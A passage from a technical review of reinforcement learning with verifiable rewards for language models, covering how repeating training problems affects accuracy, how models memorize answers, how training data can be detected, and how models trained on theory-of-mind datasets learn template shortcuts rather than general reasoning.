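| Mathematics | 15 | 79.8 | 16.0 | 43.4 | 82.9 |
| Web questions | 1 | 75.8 | 8.1 | 47.0 | 27.4 |
| Web questions | 5 | 76.4 | 10.4 | 53.5 | 81.7 |
| Web questions | 10 | 77.2 | 11.9 | 45.0 | 82.9 |
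| Web questions | 15 | 77.6 | 14.2 | 38.9 | 84.2 |

Mathematics and programming scores were level or still rising at 15 passes, so there is no general decline. The very low HumanEval scores after one pass mostly reflect how quickly each model learned the response format.

The exception is GPQA after training on web questions, where the score fell from 53.5% to 38.9%, or by 29 questions, between the fifth and fifteenth passes. If the two scores came from independent sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, and the drop would be nearly three standard errors. But this is the most striking drop in a large table, and GPQA was the noisiest benchmark. Two runs of another setting that differed only in random seed ended 4 points apart on it. The high score at five passes was probably partly luck. Even so, the final score is below the untrained model's 43.4%,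 which is odd because web questions resemble GPQA more than competition mathematics does. A language model checked the answers in this run, so flawed checking is another possible cause.

Fifteen passes also meant much less repetition here than in a typical GRPO run. Yin and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm in which a second network estimates the expected reward, so PPO doesn't need a group of responses to each problem. The model wrote one response per problem per pass, and each pass used only 4,096 of the 5,000 problems because the program dropped incomplete batches. This came to about 12 responses per problem over the whole run, while a GRPO run with groups of 16 generates 16 per problem in a single pass.

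Average accuracy can also hold steady while pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, falls. Between the fifth and twentieth passes of Chen and colleagues' run, average accuracy on MinervaMath and OlympiadBench barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yin and colleagues found no such loss with up to 32 attempts on three years of AIME exams combined. After 15 passes, pass@32 was 38.9% for the mathematics run and 42.2% for the web run, compared with 33.3% for the base model. This may be because they repeated problems less, or because a loss appears only with more attempts.

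### More problems or more kinds of problem

The number of distinct problems can matter little. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) compares reinforcement learning on 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 problems with the same mix of difficulty and topics. The larger sets did not raise the best score on AIME 2024. Difficulty had more effect. With 1,000 problems that it initially solved in one of eight attempts, a model learned more slowly than with 1,000 that it solved in seven of eight, but it ended with a higher score. A comparison of best scores can't show whether the smallest set led to an earlier decline, and because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, it would miss a modest benefit from more data.

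Yin and colleagues also trained on 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 conversation prompts with a learned reward model. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 76.4%, 78.6% and 79.2%, respectively. Each run made 15 passes over its prompts, so runs with more prompts also had more updates. The higher accuracy could therefore come from the additional prompts, the longer training or both.

Other experiments vary the number of problem types. They use programs, usually called environments, that can each generate endless new problems of one type and check the answers, so training never has to repeat a problem. *RLVE* (2025) describes training on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and testing on 50 others. It concludes that more data from the same environments is not enough for general reasoning ability and that the number of environments matters more. *ReSyn* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with the total held at about 16,000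 problems, drawn from 400, 100 or 25 environments.

Avoiding exact repeats therefore doesn't guarantee generalization, because a model that sees a new problem every time can still learn only one type of puzzle. The random subsets in the reuse experiment probably kept most of the collection's variety at 2,000 problems and lost more of it at 500. If variety matters more than the number of problems, that would help explain why accuracy held up at 25 uses per problem but not at 100.

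### The four-pass rule in pretraining

Language models first learn by predicting the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers long avoided repeating this text. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes gave nearly the same loss as an equal amount of new text and that further passes helped less and less. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, give the formula that came out of that work:

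equivalent new data = N × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−(K − 1)/R))]

N is the amount of distinct data, K is the number of passes, and R is a constant that Muennighoff and colleagues estimated at about 15.4. Four passes are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct data, 25 passes are worth one over 13.2 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than one over 16.4 times as much.

The reuse experiment seems to show that reinforcement learning tolerates much more repetition than this. A rough calculation suggests that it may not. Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to the 7-billion-parameter base model's error as the number of samples grows:

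ln(error) = 0.0359 − 0.0409 × ln(samples)

The table below shows the accuracy this curve predicts on the 500 held-out problems for a total of 50,000 samples. The last two columns are based on different assumptions about the value of a repeated problem.

| Uses per problem | Distinct problems | Equivalent new samples by the pretraining formula | Predicted accuracy if repeats follow the formula | Predicted accuracy if repeats are worthless |
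|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 25 | 2,000 | 26,300 | 31.6% | 24.0% |
| 100 | 500 | 8,200 | 28.3% | 19.6% |

If repeated problems were worthless, using each problem 25 times would have lowered accuracy by more than 9 points, and the researchers would have noticed. If repeats were worth only as much as they are in pretraining, the drop at 25 uses would be less than 2 points, or 9 problems out of 500, which could easily pass for no change. At 100 uses, the predicted drop is 5 points, which should be visible. The observed pattern is therefore about what the pretraining formula predicts, mainly because the learning curve is so shallow that halving the effective data makes little difference. So the experiment can't establish that reinforcement learning makes better use of repeated problems than pretraining makes of repeated text. The calculation is approximate,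 since the curve fits only moderately well and reflects the easy-to-hard order as well as the amount of data.

Yan and colleagues argue that, contrary to the formula, the value of each pass depends on the size of the dataset. They studied linear regression, the fitting of a weighted sum to noisy data, because they could work out the effect of repetition exactly. They define the effective reuse rate as the factor by which a dataset of N examples would have to grow for one pass over it to match K passes over the original. In their simplest case, where the inputs vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the rate is close to K as long as K is well below log N. With many more passes, it levels off at a value proportional to log N.

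A larger dataset can therefore be usefully repeated more times, but the effect is weak in this case. Going from 500 examples to 50,000 raises the natural logarithm of the dataset's size from 6.2 to 10.8, so the ceiling rises by a factor of only 1.7. For data with a few common features and a long tail of rare ones, the ceiling grows faster, as a power of N. Yan and colleagues also pretrained language models on up to 200 billion repeated tokens, and the number of passes at which the benefit levelled off rose with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

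The reuse experiment shrinks the prompt set as it raises the number of uses, so on this theory both changes hurt the model at 100 uses. Neither a limit of 25 uses nor one of 100 should carry over directly to a prompt set of another size. For instance, the run that declined after about 100 passes had 1,209 problems, more than twice the 500 in this calculation. The theory also doesn't predict a decline. In the regression model with well-chosen learning rates, passes beyond the ceiling neither help nor hurt, so a fall in held-out accuracy needs further explanation.

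The time between repeats may matter as well. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics mixed with varying amounts of ordinary web text. The order stayed the same on every pass, so adding web text lengthened the gap between repeats of each mathematics example. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked after about 30 passes with 0.05 billion tokens of web text, about 125 with 0.15 billion, and about 175 with 0.8 billion. Adding more web text beyond that made little further difference.

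Zuo and colleagues argue that a repeated example becomes useful again once the model has partly forgotten it. But their runs also varied the amount of other text. Even a 6% share of web text led to much better results than mathematics alone, although it hardly changed the spacing, so variety probably explains part of the effect. We can't tell from the reuse experiment whether spacing matters in reinforcement learning, because each problem was repeated sooner as the prompt set shrank, and the question remains open.

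### Repetition in supervised fine-tuning

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train three base models on long written solutions. ("CoT" means chain of thought, the written working before an answer.) Every run had 51,200 updates, with one solution per update. They varied the number of distinct solutions, so runs with fewer solutions made more passes over them. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

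| Passes | Distinct solutions | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

For Olmo3-7B, 32 passes over 1,600 solutions gave more than twice the accuracy of one pass over 51,200, even though the researchers had picked the learning rate that worked best for a single pass. Accuracy stopped improving at about the point where the model could predict nearly every token of its training solutions. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, reached that point first, and its accuracy peaked at 8 passes. After 128 passes, its accuracy was less than half its peak but still higher than the single-pass model's.

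Meanwhile, Olmo3-7B's loss on held-out written solutions rose substantially, which would normally count as overfitting. The model was getting worse at predicting another model's wording even as it got better at solving problems, so held-out loss is a poor substitute for held-out accuracy in this kind of training. Tan and colleagues, however, use "test loss" to mean the share of wrong answers, so a rise in their measure is a fall in accuracy.

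Much of the gain seems to come from learning to finish responses within the token limit. Models trained for one pass finished 24% of their responses, while those trained for 32 passes finished about 89%. Dividing Olmo3-7B's accuracy by these rates suggests that roughly 70% of the finished responses were correct after one pass and 44% after 32. The accuracy figures therefore overstate how much reasoning ability the repetition added, although the single-pass model didn't necessarily reason better, since it probably finished mostly on easy questions.

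Kopiczko and colleagues also trained models on solutions that ended in wrong answers. These models did about as well as those trained on correct solutions, and after 16 passes they did slightly better on AIME 2024 (40.0% against 37.3%). The models may have learned the form of a long solution from repetition more than its mathematical content. The researchers suggest that the extra passes bring out abilities the model already has, but they do not settle the cause.

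### Fresh rollouts on old problems

Repeating a problem in reinforcement learning may do less harm than repeating a written solution in fine-tuning, because the model writes new responses to the problem on every pass. GRPO also stops reinforcing the responses to a problem once all of them are correct, whereas fine-tuning keeps training the model to reproduce the same text.

Reusing the responses themselves causes a separate problem, which *When to Stop Reusing* (2026) traces to a ratio in the GRPO update. The ratio is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response, and it multiplies the token's contribution to the update. If a token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.01, the ratio is 10. If the response was correct, clipping blocks the update because the token has already become much more likely. If the response was wrong, the update would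 lower the token's probability, so clipping doesn't apply and the contribution is multiplied by the full 10. Repeated updates on old responses can make these ratios very large. Fresh responses start with a ratio of 1, even if the model has seen the problem many times.

Fresh responses to the same problem may become more alike during training, though. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) describes 200 steps of training on the DAPO problems, with 32 responses sampled for each of 300 training problems at several checkpoints. Response diversity fell steadily on all three measures, under both the DAPO and GRPO algorithms. Later visits to a problem may therefore become more like repeated passes over stored text.

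More responses per problem can't replace new problems indefinitely. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models on fixed sets of 5,000 to 6,000 problems, with 8 to 2,048 responses per problem in each batch. As the computing budget grew, the best number of responses rose and then levelled off. On the easier set, 2,048 responses were no better than 512. They expect such a limit with any fixed problem set, by analogy with supervised learning, where a larger model eventually needs more data. Their analysis can't show whether long training eventually lowered validation scores, because it kept only the checkpoints that set a new best score.

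The idea that fresh rollouts protect a model from overfitting therefore remains a conjecture. It fits the small drop in accuracy from using each problem 25 times, but so does the pretraining formula, which describes the repetition of identical text. The fine-tuning results also show that identical solutions can be useful for 16 or more passes. A direct test would train on the same 2,000 problems with the same number of updates, once with stored responses and once with fresh ones, and repeat both runs with 50,000 problems. If fresh rollouts make repetition safe, cutting the set from 50,000 problems to 2,000 should lower accuracy much more with stored responses than with fresh ones.

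## How a model can learn answers without learning a method

Even with fresh rollouts, the stored answer to each problem is the same on every pass, so a model can raise its training reward by learning the answer to each problem. This is answer memorization, in which the model answers a known problem correctly but has no method that would solve a changed version of it.

### How a lucky answer becomes a likely one

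Suppose a model can't solve a problem but still gives the correct number in 1% of its attempts, either by guessing or through errors that happen to cancel. In a group of 16 rollouts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 15%. When exactly one rollout is correct, its advantage is +3.87, and each of the 15 wrong ones gets −0.26. A well-reasoned rollout on a problem that the model solves half the time gets only about +1. The checker compares only final answers, so bad reasoning doesn't reduce the lucky rollout's reward.

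The update raises the probability of every token in the lucky rollout, including the digits of the answer. The next lucky rollout will probably contain different reasoning, but the problem and the answer will be the same. Over several passes, the updates to the reasoning partly cancel, while the updates linking the problem to its answer add up. Each success makes the next one more likely. Even if the chance stayed at 1%, the model would produce the answer about seven times in the 720 rollouts of a 45-pass run.

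Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that as a model keeps generating new responses, the features that correlate with reward accumulate and the rest average out. They see this as a strength of reinforcement learning. It should be one when training covers many different problems, because a sound method earns reward on all of them and no single answer does. But on any one problem, a memorized correct answer always earns reward, while a method earns it only when the model carries it out correctly.

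Several things slow memorization. An answer has to appear in a rollout before training can reinforce it, which may be why Yue and colleagues found so few newly solvable problems after RLVR. Clipping also limits the pace. If a token's probability can rise by only 20% per step, it takes about 25 steps to go from 1% to 90%. Solved problems also drop out of the update, so training doesn't push the model to store the answer to a problem it already solves by a sound method. Memorization is therefore most likely on problems that the model sometimes gets right but can't reason through.

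### How much information the rewards carry

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates how much a model can learn from each rollout. The update is a direction multiplied by the advantage. The direction depends only on text the model itself wrote, so it carries no information about the stored answers. That information comes only through the advantage, which carries at most log₂ B bits if it can take B distinguishable values. For a right-or-wrong reward, this is about one bit per rollout. In supervised fine-tuning, the model gets roughly one bit from every token of a written solution, which may be thousands of tokens long.

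We can apply the estimate to the 45-pass run on the DAPO problems. The answers are whole numbers, and 10 bits are enough to pick out one number from about a thousand.

| Quantity | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Storing every answer | 17,000 × 10 | 170,000 |
| Most that one pass can supply | 17,000 × 16 | 272,000 |
| Most that 45 passes can supply | 17,000 × 16 × 45 | 12.2 million |

The rewards in the full run could in principle supply 72 times the 170,000 bits needed to store every answer, and even a single pass could supply enough. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that a network can hold about 2 bits per parameter, so the answers would fit in 85,000 of the model's 7 billion parameters.

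This calculation gives an upper limit and doesn't show that memorization happens. The model may use the same information to improve its method or its formatting. The limit is far too high for hard problems, because a reward that is nearly always zero carries little information. At a success rate of 1%, the reward carries 0.08 bits per rollout, and if the model never earns a reward, it learns nothing.

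A small experiment shows how slow learning from right-or-wrong feedback can be. In *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, bledden had models memorize a random number between 1 and N. As predicted, across 60 training runs supervised learning needed a fixed number of examples whatever N was, while reinforcement learning needed a number of attempts proportional to N. With 1,000 equally likely answers, a model would need about 1,000 rollouts to hit the right one, or about 62 passes with 16 rollouts per problem. An answer that the model already gives 1% of the time would come up after about 6 passes. In a run of ordinary length, a model is therefore much more likely to memorize answers it already gives occasionally.

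Morris and colleagues left the model almost no room to store answers during training. They trained only 13 numbers, totaling 26 bytes (208 bits), to adjust a 7-billion-parameter model whose other weights stayed fixed. After three passes over GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 grade-school word problems, accuracy on unseen problems from the same source rose from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers hold less than 3 bits per hundred training problems, so the gain can't have come from stored answers. Some of it may come from formatting, since the same model scores 88% before this training in another of the paper's evaluations.

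In training on 8,523 harder problems, average accuracy over six test sets rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 55.2% with full training. Thirteen parameters are too few to store the answers to that many problems, so about two thirds of the improvement from full training didn't require memorizing them. But full training leaves plenty of capacity for memorizing answers, and the experiment can't show how a model uses that capacity over many passes through the data.

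### Right answers from bad reasoning

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) gives an example of a lucky rollout. The problem is to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are not negative. The left side equals twice the larger of x + y and z, so the region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, and its volume is 32. The model instead described the region as a square, gave it corners with negative coordinates, calculated an area of 256 and multiplied by 1/8. This also gives 32, so the response received full reward.

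The researchers trained three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and looked at hard problems, those with an initial success rate below 10%. They called a hard problem unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct rollout during training but still solved the problem in fewer than 10% of attempts at the end. Depending on the model, 17% to 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable. Another language model graded the reasoning in rollouts with correct answers and gave the lowest grades on the unlearnable problems.

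In a comparison of the weight changes that correct rollouts would cause, those from unlearnable problems had little in common with those from the rest of the training set. Reinforcing a lucky rollout on an unlearnable problem would therefore do little for any other problem, as one would expect if it taught an isolated answer.

The model was slow to memorize answers to these problems, even though they seem the most likely to be memorized, since correct answers earned reward despite poor reasoning. Rewards stayed low even when the researchers extended sampling and replayed old successes so that every group of eight contained one correct rollout. They also stayed low when a model trained only on unlearnable problems for many passes, with 64 rollouts per problem.

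Models may memorize answers later in training. Chen, He and Zhao note that in longer runs, the reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply while validation performance dropped. In another run, they added similar problems and simpler subproblems to the unlearnable ones. The reward on the original problems improved slightly after 60 steps, but validation accuracy had levelled off early and pass@16 had been falling since step 20. They describe the improvement as likely overfitting. Late memorization of answers would produce this pattern, although they didn't test the model on changed versions of the problems.

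*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib et al., 2026) repeated the work with five training runs of the smallest model on 1,023 problems. The reward on unlearnable problems did improve, by 4.2 percentage points per 100 steps, compared with 11.2 points on hard problems that the model learned normally. Which problems were labelled unlearnable also depended on the exclusion rule. The original rule, which excluded a problem if any of the five runs had produced no correct rollout for it, selected 74 of 292 candidates. Excluding only problems for which all five runs had produced none left 228. Testing a single checkpoint twice reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between runs, so most of it was sampling noise.

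The replication also weakens the evidence from weight changes. A problem with few correct rollouts gives a noisier estimate of its weight change, which makes it look less similar to the others. Easy problems had 2.3 times the similarity score of unlearnable ones, but only 1.5 times once the researchers used equal numbers of correct rollouts. So some problems do improve slowly and seem to be outliers, but it is much less certain which ones. The slow improvement could itself be memorization, because it is a rise in reward on the training problems.

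### Blocking updates to the answer

If a model memorizes through updates to its answer tokens, blocking those updates should help. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set the update to zero for tokens inside the answer box and updated the rest of the response as usual. However, they trained without stored answers, rewarding each rollout mainly by the share of its group that gave the same answer.

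Earlier methods of this kind rewarded agreement without blocking any updates. On 7,500 MATH problems, their accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. The number of different answers in each batch fell at the same time, until the model gave the same answer to every problem. With updates on answer tokens blocked, training stayed stable. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 43.3% accuracy over nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when trained on true answers. Majority voting, the simplest of the earlier methods, averaged 41.4% at its best checkpoint.

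The collapse shows that a model can earn reward by changing its answer tokens without improving its reasoning. But giving the same answer to every problem earns reward only when the reward depends on agreement. With stored answers, that response would be wrong on almost every problem, and memorization would require the model to link each problem to its own answer. The new method changed the reward as well as adding the blocking, so the benchmark scores don't isolate the effect of either. Blocking is also incomplete, because the reasoning can state the answer before the box begins. A test of answer memorization would block the same tokens in a long run with stored answers and compare accuracy on held-out problems.

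Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, also found that training mainly affected the answer. They followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of RLVR on GSM8K and trained simple classifiers on its internal activity. A classifier could tell early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer token with an AUROC of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same classifier did little better than chance on the reasoning steps. This is weak evidence of memorization, because a model that had only learned to present its answers differently might give the same result.

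### Removing part of the weight change

Rank-1 substitution, the experiment in which Ye, Dang and colleagues kept only the strongest component of the weight change, tries to separate useful learning from overfitting inside the weights. The total change in a weight matrix since the start of training can be written as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one input pattern (v) by adding one output pattern (u), with a strength (σ) that decreases from one term to the next. The researchers kept the first term, scaled it up to the size of the whole change, and added it to the original weights before each new stretch of training.

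This greatly reduced the Qwen model's training reward on arithmetic puzzles but barely lowered its test accuracy. A Llama model trained on GSM8K gave the same result. The researchers call the extra reward in the ordinary GRPO runs implicit reward overfitting.

The extra reward can reflect memorized answers only if problems were repeated during training. The puzzle run used 32 problems per step, so 500 steps would cover 16,000 problems. If the collection was larger than that, the model never saw a problem twice, and the gap would need another explanation, such as different sampling settings in training and testing. Scoring both models on training and held-out problems under identical settings would show whether the gap is real.

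The discarded terms are also useful, as the drop in safety scores showed. In a separate test, the researchers removed all but the first term a single time, after training had finished. Four models trained only with RLVR lost between 3.8 and 4.5 points on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, and about 3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A fifth model improved, but its training had also included supervised fine-tuning. The researchers don't recommend the method as a remedy for overfitting. Their evidence that part of the reward gain fits only the training problems comes from two runs, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

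### Tests on the training problems themselves

The most direct test is to change a training problem slightly and see whether the model can still solve it. *Logic-RL* (2025) does this with logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. The model trained on fewer than 5,000 puzzles for 3,600 steps. At 8 puzzles per step, that is about six passes. The researchers then changed what one character said, or put the statements in a different order, and calculated

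memorization score = accuracy on training puzzles × (1 − share of solved puzzles still solved after the change)

A model that solves 90% of the training puzzles and still solves 80% of those after the change scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

During reinforcement learning, accuracy on unseen puzzles rose a lot, while the memorization score hardly rose and sometimes fell. Fine-tuning the same model on its own correct responses raised the memorization score quickly but improved accuracy on unseen puzzles only slightly. Lucky guesses must have been common during reinforcement learning, since a three-person puzzle has only eight possible answers, but they didn't lead to much memorization.

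This is good evidence that several passes of RLVR don't necessarily make a model memorize answers, but the puzzles are a favourable case. One procedure solves them all, so updates from different puzzles should reinforce each other more than updates from a mixed set of competition problems would. Reordering a puzzle's statements also leaves its answer unchanged, so a model that had memorized the answer could still pass that version of the test.

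Another approach is to compare accuracy on training problems with accuracy on similar problems left out of training. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) describes a run that trained on 640 problems, including 64 from MATH-500, and held back another 64. Both sets of 64 contained only problems the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The table gives average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem, before training and after two passes.

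| Problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 64 in training | 14.1% | 17.0% |
| 64 held back | 13.2% | 8.8% |

The gap between the two sets widened from 0.9 to 8.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 15.9. If the widening is real, the model overfit to particular problems after only two passes. But the interval nearly reaches zero, and most of the change is a decline on the held-back problems. The gap also doesn't show whether the model memorized answers or found methods that work only on those 64 problems. Asking for each answer with no written reasoning would help distinguish the two, because a memorized answer needs no working. The comparison with held-back problems would still be essential, since RLVR can also bring out answers that a model memorized in pretraining, a possibility that *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines.

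The same experiment shows why standard tests for memorized text miss this kind of learning. Those tests check whether a known text, here the written solution to a problem, is unusually predictable to the model. One such test identified the training problems with an AUROC of 0.91 after two passes of supervised fine-tuning, but 0.49, about chance, after RLVR. RLVR never shows the model the written solution, so the model doesn't learn its wording.

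Tests based on the model's own responses work better. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* describes a detector that samples several responses to a problem and measures how similar the closest ones are, since responses to training problems tend to be more alike. Its AUROC averaged 0.70 over eight models, compared with 0.60 for the best earlier method. For four of the models, the unseen problems came from different exams than the training problems, so differences in difficulty may have helped the detector. In the four controlled cases, the average was 0.68. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports weaker traces of training on problems the base model already handled well, as expected if solved problems produce little training signal.

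The model's responses may have become more similar because it settled on a few ways of working through each problem, not because it memorized answers. Responses to most training problems fell into two to four groups with similar reasoning, and the phrases that became most repetitive were algebraic steps.

Models can even reproduce the training questions. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) prompted Open-Reasoner-Zero, a publicly available reasoning model, with only the opening words of its usual prompt format and sampled 100,000 continuations. Some contained a training question word for word, followed by reasoning and the correct answer. After reinforcement learning, the probability of some training questions had risen from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

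This is surprising because the training objective covers only the model's responses, not the questions. The researchers do not identify the cause. One possibility is that responses often begin by restating the problem, so an update that reinforces a correct response also reinforces the wording of the question. A model can memorize a question without memorizing its answer. In the example the researchers print, the model reproduces a polynomial division problem exactly and then starts solving it by long division.

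## Theory-of-mind training: learning the patterns of a dataset

A model can do well on unseen problems from its training dataset and still have learned little that is useful elsewhere. Testing on these problems detects a model that has only memorized answers, but they may share a pattern with the training problems that leads to the right answer without the intended reasoning.

Some of the clearest examples come from theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne then moves it to a box. Sally will look in the basket, because she didn't see Anne move the marble. Researchers have generated thousands of such stories to test language models. A program can check the answers, so the stories also work as training problems for RLVR.

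### Seven training mixtures

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three datasets, using 900 items from each. Hi-ToM has template stories in which characters move objects and leave rooms. FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, so some of them miss part of what is said. ExploreToM has stories generated to be difficult for language models. The researchers trained a model on each of the seven possible combinations of these datasets for 10 passes, with 8 rollouts per item, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score.

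They tested every model on unseen items from all three collections and on two tasks not used in training. The first, OpenToM, is a separate collection of longer stories. The second, the FANToM list task, uses the same conversations as FANToM but requires the model to list every character who knows a fact, whereas the training task was a choice between two answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

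| Trained on | FANToM | Hi-ToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain prompt | 20.5 | 40.6 | 60.5 | 55.3 | 29.6 |
| Untrained, step-by-step prompt | 27.0 | 44.4 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| FANToM | 91.5 | 41.7 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| Hi-ToM | 18.5 | 82.9 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| ExploreToM | 14.5 | 37.1 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 93.0 | 71.7 | 59.5 | 61.8 | 44.0 |
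| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | 24.0 | 81.2 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 45.9 |
| FANToM and ExploreToM | 91.0 | 42.5 | 79.0 | 56.9 | 43.6 |
| All three | 92.0 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Every model did well on unseen items from the datasets it was trained on. Training on FANToM, for example, raised accuracy on unseen FANToM items from 20.5% to 91.5%, so the model didn't just memorize answers. On OpenToM, however, all seven models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model with step-by-step prompting. The OpenToM test has about 600 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and none of the seven scores clearly differs from the untrained model's. Training on more datasets didn't improve OpenToM accuracy.

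Some scores fell after training. On FANToM, the model trained on ExploreToM got 14.5%, down at least three standard errors from the untrained model's 27% with step-by-step prompting. With a plain prompt, the untrained model scored only 6 points higher than the trained one, so part of the drop may be the loss of whatever step-by-step prompting had added. All of these scores are far below the 50% that guessing should give on a two-way choice, so the untrained model must have been making a systematic mistake, perhaps assuming that absent characters knew what the others had said. Correcting one consistent mistake can raise a score a lot without much new ability.

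The list task results suggest that the FANToM model learned something this narrow. It answered 91.5% of two-way questions correctly but only 40.9% of list questions, slightly below the untrained model's 43%. A list is harder to get exactly right, which may hide a small improvement, but a model that had learned to track who heard what should have improved noticeably.

Over the 10 passes, accuracy kept rising on unseen items from the training sources but stayed flat or fell on other sources. Sarangi and Salam call this overfitting, though the gains on unseen items show that the model was not overfitting to its particular training problems. Stopping early would have helped little, because accuracy on other sources never rose much.

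### Why the hardest questions became the easiest

Hi-ToM contains questions about nested beliefs. A first-order question asks where Emma thinks the pear is. A fourth-order question asks where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the collection and found that models did worse as the order rose. Sarangi and Salam found the same for their untrained model, but training on orders 1 to 3 reversed the pattern. They also trained models on questions of a single order.

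| Order of question | Untrained | Trained on order 1 | Trained on order 4 | Trained on orders 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8 | 75.0 | 35.0 | 73.3 |
| 2 | 48.3 | 56.7 | 52.5 | 77.5 |
| 3 | 29.2 | 38.3 | 73.3 | 86.7 |
| 4 | 34.2 | 27.5 | 85.8 | 94.2 |

The model trained on orders 1 to 3 scored 73.3% on first-order questions and 94.2% on fourth-order questions, which it had never seen. These percentages are consistent with a test of 120 questions per order, and if so, the gap is more than four standard errors. A model that reasoned through each layer of belief should do no better with four layers than with one. Sarangi and Salam therefore suspect that the model was exploiting a pattern in the templates that is stronger in higher-order questions.

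The structure of the stories suggests one such pattern. In an example from He and colleagues, five characters enter a workshop that contains a pear. They leave one at a time, and some move the pear before they go. Each character sees everything that happens until they leave. If nobody talks afterwards, the answer to any nested question is the pear's location at the first departure of a character named in the question.

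If the named characters are chosen at random, as He et al. describe, the first of the five to leave is named in 20% of first-order questions and 80% of fourth-order ones. A model that always answered with the pear's location at the first departure would therefore be right at least 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time on first- to fourth-order questions. It would do a little better in practice, because the pear doesn't always move between departures. The model trained only on fourth-order questions scored 35%, 52.5%, 73.3% and 85.8%, close to what this crude rule would give.

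This match is only suggestive, because many Hi-ToM stories have several chapters or characters who deceive one another, and the researchers didn't test whether the model uses this rule. The model trained on orders 1 to 3 must use more than this rule, since it got 73.3% on first-order questions. Higher-order questions could also be easier for a model that tracks beliefs, because it can ignore most events after the first departures. So the reversal shows that the templates make higher-order answers easier to find. The failure on other collections is better evidence that the model relied on the templates.

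Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a different rule, which is to answer with where the object was when the outermost character in the question left (Isabella, in "where does Isabella think Emma thinks the pear is"). The rule is right for 95% of Hi-ToM questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones. It isn't valid reasoning, because if Emma left early, Isabella knows that Emma's belief is out of date. It also shouldn't work this well if the questions name characters in random order, since the outermost of four would leave first only a quarter of the time. The questions they tested probably name characters in a less random order than the original description suggests.

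In an earlier study, *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models for two passes on 3,200 items from ExploreToM and Hi-ToM's story generator. Even a 0.5-billion-parameter model improved from 23.8% to 85.8% on unseen fourth-order questions. But as accuracy rose, the smaller models nearly stopped writing out their reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM accuracy doubled to 79%. Fine-tuning on answers alone worked about as well as reinforcement learning. The researchers concluded that a model may be able to solve these benchmarks without explicitly simulating anyone's beliefs.

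The models also improved on ToMi, an older dataset that was not used in training. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because Hi-ToM's questions follow the design of ToMi's, so the two datasets may share the same patterns.

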